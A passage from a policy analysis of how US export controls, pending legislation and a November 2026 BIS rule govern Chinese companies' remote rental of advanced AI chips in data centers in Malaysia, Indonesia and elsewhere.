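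Critics also thought the definition of a reportable model was far too broad. Feldgoise and Dohmen noted that most recent language models could write computer code and might therefore count as potentially useful for cyberattacks. They recommended a compute threshold. The trade associations added that cloud companies didn't readily have information about how customers trained or protected their models. They asked BIS to handle the AI reports in a separate rule and consider limiting them to "countries of concern." Such a limit would still have required reports on Chinese customers, but not on companies in allied countries.

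Feldgoise and Dohmen supported the identity checks but wanted BIS to delay the AI reports until allies had similar rules, because foreign developers might otherwise leave American clouds. They also asked why BIS focused more on how people trained a model than on how they used it. The question was reasonable because the rule was meant to prevent cyberattacks, and attackers can do harm with a model that someone else trained. Criminals had recently used Meta's freely available Llama 2. Training was the right thing to watch if the government also wanted to know how quickly Chinese developers were advancing, but BIS had not given that as a reason.

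The Center for AI Policy's *Comment on the Commerce Department's Proposed Cloud Computing Rules* (2024) asked for a stronger rule. The advocacy group observed that BIS would mostly read companies' descriptions of their procedures and have few ways to check whether the companies followed them. It suggested that each provider submit a small random sample of real cases every year. It also wanted reports on foreign customers whose use of the cloud could make biological, chemical or nuclear weapons easier to develop.

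An agency normally answers comments when it issues the final rule. BIS never gave the 2024 comments that kind of formal reply.

### What became of the proposal

The comment period closed on April 29, 2024. The Biden administration did not finish the rule in the almost nine months it had left. On January 20, 2025, his first day back in office, Trump revoked Biden's AI order.

The revocation removed the presidential instruction behind the AI reports, which Trump's 2021 order didn't call for. It also weakened the basis for the duties on foreign resellers, though probably less, because the 2021 order already covered people who sublet cloud services. The basic identity checks and the special measures came from the 2021 order, which the revocation didn't affect. In June 2025 Trump amended the 2015 order that declared the cyber emergency, but he didn't end the emergency. BIS could therefore have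 continued with a narrower rule.

BIS doesn't seem to have made the rule final. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in an online archive of AI laws and policies, lists the rule as proposed and not enacted. The entry is based on a March 2025 copy of the document, so it can't by itself rule out later action. But the CNAS fellow writing in *Issues in Science and Technology* also describes cloud companies as having no binding duty to verify their customers, which would be wrong if the rule had taken effect.

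The revocation can't explain the delay in 2024, and BIS did not need Biden's order to require the identity checks. The objections from cloud companies and the conflict with the Stored Communications Act may have slowed the work, but BIS has not publicly explained why it stopped. BIS expected to give companies up to a year to comply with a final rule. If it had issued one as soon as comments closed, American cloud companies might have been checking their foreign customers by the spring of 2025, a few months before Indosat installed INF Tech's chips in Jakarta, where the rule would not have applied.

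## Could the government have closed the gap sooner?

The government probably could have closed the gap sooner. In November 2026 BIS restricted large rentals to Chinese companies under a 2018 law, without waiting for Congress to add to it. BIS could have written much the same rule in 2023, when it asked the public what to do about cloud providers. But many people in Washington believed that it couldn't, and they may still turn out to be right about chips already installed abroad.

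### Licensing the rental or licensing the chip

The Export Control Reform Act lets BIS regulate exports, reexports and in-country transfers of goods, software and technology. BIS has said since 2009 that a company selling computing time does none of these things. Many people therefore thought BIS needed a new statute before it could stop a Malaysian data center from renting to ByteDance. *Remote Access Bill Passes House* (2024), a client note from the law firm Akin Gump, said existing law gave the government authority over chip exports but not over foreigners' remote access to the chips. As late as August 2026, The Next Web said it was unclear whether BIS could police cloud deals at all.

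Representative Lawler drafted the Remote Access Security Act on the same assumption, that BIS lacked the power to control remote access. The 2026 version adds remote access to ten sections of the 2018 act, often right beside the words "in-country transfer." The additions would probably be unnecessary if BIS already had that power, although legislators sometimes pass a law just to settle a doubt.

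The opposing view is that BIS could have closed the gap through its control of chip exports, without regulating the rental itself. Somebody has to ship the chips before anyone can rent them, and BIS can require a license for the shipment and set conditions on how the buyer uses them. Since 2022 it had required licenses for chips bound for supercomputers in China, a rule based on how the buyer will use them. In October 2024 it began offering advance approval to trusted foreign data centers, which could then receive chips without individual licenses. Export Compliance Daily (2024) reported that the conditions of approval could include blocking access by people who work for entities or countries "of concern," a restriction on data center users that BIS based on its control of the hardware.

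These positions conflict less than they seem to. BIS could not require a license for the contract between Indosat and INF Tech, but it could require one for the servers that Aivres sold to Indosat. However, BIS could attach conditions only to a license, and a Malaysian or Indonesian operator generally didn't need one. BIS would first have had to create a license requirement, either for the country or for data centers with Chinese tenants. It had already created a worldwide requirement for Chinese-owned buyers in 2023.

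The argument that BIS needed a new statute was much stronger for chips that operators abroad had already received without conditions, and for chips that never leave the United States.

### The 2024 bill

The House passed the first version of Lawler's bill on September 9, 2024, without a recorded vote. According to the Congressional Record's *Remote Access Security Act* (2024), Lawler told members that once the bill became law, "all exports of chips, including through the cloud, will be prohibited." This overstated the bill, which gave BIS the power to regulate remote access but did not itself prohibit any rental.

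The bill would therefore have changed nothing for a Malaysian data center with a Chinese tenant on the day the president signed it. BIS would first have had to write a rule before it could require a license for the operator to let the tenant use the chips. But the rule could have covered chips installed years earlier, because the bill applied to access as well as shipment.

The bill covered foreigners' remote use of items on BIS's control list if that use might pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy. Its examples were training AI models that could escape human control, automate cyberattacks or help people make weapons of mass destruction. Tencent could have argued that an ordinary chatbot could do none of these things, and BIS could have answered that the bill listed them only as examples.

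The Senate received the bill the next day and sent it to the Banking Committee (U.S. Congress, *H.R. 8152*, 2024). The Senate had less than four months to act before that Congress ended, and the bill expired. Lawler introduced a new version in April 2025. He also tried to attach the text to larger bills, most recently in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, dated June 2026.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

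In January 2025, a week before leaving office, the Biden administration tried to control chips almost everywhere through the AI Diffusion Rule, which required no new statute. Under the rule, a Malaysian operator would have needed US permission to buy a large number of Nvidia chips, whoever its customers were.

The rule also limited how much computing power most countries could import. Each got a basic quota of 790 million TPP, or roughly 50,000 high-end chips, according to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*. A government could double its quota by giving Washington certain assurances. By Nvidia's published figures, one chip in a GB200 rack performs about 5,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second, which gives it a TPP of 40,000. The chips that Aolani planned to install for ByteDance would have come to

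36,000 × 40,000 = 1.44 billion TPP.

This one project would have needed nearly twice Malaysia's basic quota, or about 90% of the doubled quota. INF Tech's cluster in Jakarta would have fit easily within Indonesia's, so the quota alone would not have stopped it.

The *AI Diffusion Rule*, issued by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), also covered renting. For some exports, the buyer had to certify that it would not pass the chips on without authorization, including by offering them as infrastructure as a service, according to JD Supra. Above 253 million in total processing performance (TPP), or about 6,300 of these Blackwell chips, BIS had to receive the certification before the first shipment. The rule also added a "red flag" for cloud infrastructure providers to BIS's list of warning signs that should make companies look harder at a customer.

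Representative Gabe Amo, a Rhode Island Democrat, later told the House that US law did not explicitly cover remote access, but that Biden had taken steps against it in the AI Diffusion Rule. Both statements can be true, because the rule worked through licenses for chips. If Amo was right about the rule, BIS already had a way to act without a new law.

The rule failed because of its other provisions. The Trump administration dropped it in May 2025 amid protests from industry and from US partners and allies, according to Morrison Foerster. CSIS, a Washington research group, warned in its critique *The AI Diffusion Framework* of the damage to countries such as Malaysia, which was on track to have the world's third-largest data center industry by 2026. CSIS also thought the limits might push countries toward open-source AI, where China was the leading contributor.

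These are objections to rationing chips among friendly countries, so BIS could have met them by dropping the quotas and keeping a license requirement for data centers with large Chinese tenants. Eighteen months later it did something close to that. BIS almost certainly knew about the tenants. In ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*, a discussion of the new rule, one speaker said that Malaysia was adding about three gigawatts of data center capacity and that much of it was for ByteDance and other Chinese companies.

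### The draft on Malaysia and Thailand

The administration said it would replace the AI Diffusion Rule but took a long time to settle on a replacement. In 2025 Commerce drafted a rule to restrict chip sales to Malaysia and Thailand, then shelved it along with other drafts, The Next Web reports.

This draft would again have required Malaysian operators to get permission to buy chips, which would have given BIS a chance to ask who would be renting them. BIS might not have objected to a Chinese tenant, because Commerce was worried about diversion, meaning chips that leave Malaysia for China, and a ByteDance cluster that stayed in Malaysia would not have counted. The draft also left out Indonesia, so it wouldn't have affected INF Tech.

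Still, a license requirement in mid-2025 would have come more than half a year before Aolani's plan for 36,000 Blackwell chips. It is not publicly clear why Commerce shelved the draft.

### A bill and a rule in the same week

On January 12, 2026, the House passed the new version of Lawler's bill 369 to 22, with 39 members not voting, according to The Lobby's tracking page for the bill, *Remote Access Security Act*. The Foreign Affairs Committee had approved it 51 to 0.

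Representative Michael Baumgartner, a Washington Republican, described almost exactly the Malaysian case. He said that if a Chinese company wanted to rent a cluster of controlled chips in an overseas data center, Commerce could require a license after determining that the access put national security at risk. The debate and the bill's text are in the Congressional Record's *Remote Access Security Act* (2026). Like its predecessor, the bill would have changed nothing in Malaysia until BIS acted. It no longer listed dangerous uses and left the Secretary of Commerce to decide which uses "could pose a serious risk." Baker McKenzie's *US House Passes Remote Access Security Act* took this to mean that BIS might not restrict some cloud services.

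The bill went to the Senate Banking Committee, where the 2024 version had expired. Baker McKenzie doubted that it was politically important enough to get Senate floor time under normal procedure, but thought it might pass by unanimous consent. That process is faster, but a single senator can block it, and Nvidia had a strong incentive to find one who would. The Senate had not passed the bill when BIS issued its own rule in November.

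The best evidence that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) could already control remote access is the rule it issued three days after the House vote, which relaxed its policy on H200 sales to China. The rule required applicants to list remote users from China and seven other places. It also required the data center receiving the chips to manage and limit what it rented to its own customers, for inference as well as training. BIS cited its ordinary powers under the 2018 act and issued the rule without first seeking public comment, which the act allows.

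None of this applied to a data center in Malaysia, because the new policy covered only exports to China and Macau. A buyer in Shenzhen had to keep unauthorized remote users off its H200s, but a buyer in Johor didn't have to do so even for much faster Blackwell chips, because it needed no license.

These terms came with a better chance at a license for Chinese buyers, and nobody had to apply. Imposing similar terms on Malaysian companies that could already buy freely would have been a new burden and a much larger diplomatic step. That is a good reason for caution, but it has little to do with whether BIS had the authority.

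### The review of August 2026

BIS's enforcement staff began reviewing Chinese access to Nvidia chips abroad a few days after the White House accused Moonshot of using chips in Thailand. According to The Next Web, they set out to make one list of countries where smugglers bought restricted chips to move into China and another of countries where Chinese companies used chips remotely. The second list was an odd task for an enforcement office, because remote use was not generally illegal.

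Being on a list would not have required a Malaysian data center to change anything. The list could help officials write a new rule, but BIS couldn't fine an operator for a rental that was lawful at the time. By the end of August, Commerce was planning such a rule for the autumn, according to AsiaAI.FYI's *U.S. Cloud Export Controls* (2026), which relied on a South Korean trade publication.

### How the November rule works

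The rule BIS published on November 19 requires a license to ship advanced chips to any data center abroad if the seller knows that it will supply a large amount of compute to companies headquartered in China or another Country Group D:5 country, or in Macau. The seller therefore has to find out who the operator's tenants are. The rule does not classify renting as an export. Wiley concludes that BIS has materially narrowed its old position on cloud services but has not entirely overturned it.

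A large amount means more than 12 million TPP. A GB200 rack holds 72 chips at 40,000 TPP each, or 2.88 million, so the threshold comes to

12,000,000 ÷ 2,880,000 ≈ 4.2 racks.

The table sets the two best-known deals beside it, along with the quota that Malaysia would have had under the AI Diffusion Rule.

| | TPP | Blackwell racks | Multiple of the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2026 threshold | 12 million | 4.2 | 1 |
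| INF Tech in Jakarta | 92 million | 32 | 7.7 |
| Malaysia's basic quota, January 2025 | 790 million | 274 | 66 |
| ByteDance and Aolani in Malaysia (planned) | 1.44 billion | 500 | 120 |

Even INF Tech, which people cited as proof that the rentals were small, rented several times the amount of hardware that would have required a license. An operator with five racks for Chinese customers would also have needed one.

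Morrison Foerster describes several provisions that make the threshold harder to avoid. BIS adds up the compute in data centers that share resources, balance workloads and copy data as one system. It also ignores the usual allowance for foreign products with only a small amount of controlled American content, so building the chips into a foreign-made server doesn't avoid the threshold.

The rule also covers an operator that buys chips for local customers and later rents them to a Chinese company. The EAR define an in-country transfer as a change in an item's end use or end user within the same foreign country, so a chip can be transferred without moving or changing owners. BIS treats the rental to the Chinese company as a change in end use.

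The separate license requirement covers chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, whoever the tenants are. It revives the idea behind the shelved draft and extends it to three more countries. American-owned companies are exempt from this requirement if the exporter files reports, but the requirement for Chinese tenants still applies to them. An American cloud company in Johor could therefore receive chips for its other customers without a license, but chips for a large ByteDance cluster would need one.

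### Why it took until November

BIS wrote the rule under powers it had held since 2018, so it had not needed a new statute to control new shipments. It could have controlled them in November 2023, together with the headquarters rule, or in May 2025, when it abandoned the AI Diffusion Rule. Even May 2025 was about five months before Indosat finished installing INF Tech's servers.

BIS lawyers may have sincerely doubted at the time that the agency had the power to regulate remote access. BIS had told companies since 2009 that cloud services were outside its rules, so it had reason to be careful, and the House's 369 to 22 vote to grant the power gave the impression that BIS lacked it. But BIS attached remote-access conditions to chips in October 2024 and again in January 2026, so any doubts can't have been very broad.

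Politics explains more of the delay, at least under Trump. When it announced the rule, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) said that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written it and directed its release. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan that they had never before seen BIS issue a rule it hadn't written. If other parts of the government had to write the rule, the obstacle was probably in Commerce or in a disagreement between departments. The announcement's wording also lets Commerce distance itself from the result.

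Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had complained that Commerce was late in restricting sales to Megaspeed. Trump suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick may have waited to avoid a "blow up" with China, Tang reports. Trump was talking about one company, but the same worry would have applied even more to a rental rule affecting ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent at once.

It evidently did not apply in November, because the rule came out on the day Trump left for Asia, where he expected to meet Xi Jinping. By then Commerce was facing criticism over Megaspeed, and Nvidia's chief executive had just resigned. The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule*, published the day he resigned, said the rule could help the department answer its critics. The scandal probably affected the timing more than the decision to write a rule, because Commerce was already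 planning one in August.

The Biden administration's delay is harder to explain by fear of upsetting China, because it imposed so many controls. BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule fifteen months after asking its question about cloud providers. In the meantime, it proposed making American cloud companies identify their foreign customers, which would not have covered Malaysian owners. It then made its remedy part of a worldwide plan that the next administration was likely to reject. A narrow rule on Chinese tenants might have survived the change of president, but Trump's officials were willing to shelve narrow drafts too.

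Acting earlier would not have closed the gap completely. Chinese companies could have used shell companies, as Alibaba did at Megaspeed, and BIS might have granted some of the licenses. But more chips went abroad with every month of delay, and a control on shipments can't cover chips that have already been shipped. ChinaTalk estimates that by April 2026 Chinese companies were using about a million H100 equivalents abroad. BIS now has to regulate those chips through the part of its rule that is easiest to challenge in court.

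### What a court could still decide

A company would find it hard to challenge the rule as it applies to new shipments. Sending a Blackwell chip from Taiwan to Johor is a reexport of an item that BIS controls, and the 2018 act lets BIS require a license for that. For decades, BIS has based license requirements on the buyer's identity and plans.

The case is harder to decide when an operator already has the chips and then takes on a Chinese tenant. The operator would argue that its end use is still renting out computing time and that only the customer has changed. It could cite BIS's own opinions that the customer receives a service, not the chip. BIS would answer that training models for ByteDance is a different end use from running a Malaysian bank's software. Both readings are reasonable, and since a 2024 Supreme Court decision, judges no longer have to defer to an agency's reading of an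 unclear statute.

BIS's position looks weakest for data centers that already had large Chinese tenants before the rule and now need a license to keep serving them. If Aolani keeps renting the same H100s to ByteDance as it has since February 2025, neither the chips' use nor their user has changed, and it is hard to identify an export, reexport or transfer. This may be why BIS warned such operators only of "future export restrictions," since it can deny them more chips even if it can't punish them for how they use the ones they have.

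That threat may be enough in practice, particularly in Malaysia, where operators that aren't American-owned now need a license for every new advanced chip. An operator could win its case and still be unable to replace its aging H100s.

Getting into court would also be difficult. The section of the 2018 act that lets BIS skip public comment also exempts its export control work from the usual law on judicial review of agencies. A challenger would have to show that BIS had plainly exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution, or wait until BIS tried to penalize it and raise the argument as a defense. Most operators would rather apply for the license than do either.

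Opponents of the rule could cite Lawler's bill to argue that Congress was asked for this power and has not granted it. Courts usually give little weight to bills that Congress didn't pass, since members may have thought the bill unnecessary or not gotten to it. BIS could also point out that the bill is broader than the rule.

### What the rule leaves out

The largest omission is the United States, where a domestic sale is still not an export and an in-country transfer, by definition, can't take place. Large clusters are therefore now legally easier to rent in Virginia than in Johor. A Chinese company can still rent thousands of Blackwell chips from an American cloud provider's US data centers without anyone needing a license, unless the work is for weapons or military intelligence.

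A rule meant to limit AI training by Chinese companies could shift some of it to Google or Microsoft instead, which may suit officials who want to monitor it.

BIS probably can't close this gap with another rule about shipments. Lawler's bill could, because it defines remote access by the foreign user's location relative to the chip and doesn't require the chip to be abroad. It would also let BIS license the tenant directly and reach older chips overseas without finding a transfer. So part of the problem did require Congress to act, but BIS could have required a license for the Blackwell deals in Jakarta and Malaysia at the time.

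Chinese companies can also still rent smaller amounts. One company could take four racks from each of ten unrelated operators without any operator crossing the threshold. Forty scattered racks would be of little use for training one large model, but they could serve many users or run experiments. Morrison Foerster expects the threshold and the method of adding up sites to be key subjects of public comment. The exemption for recommendation systems leaves another gap, because ByteDance could take the chips that run TikTok's recommendations during the day and use them to train a model at night. An operator that allowed this would need a license, but the requirement could be enforced only if someone detected the training.
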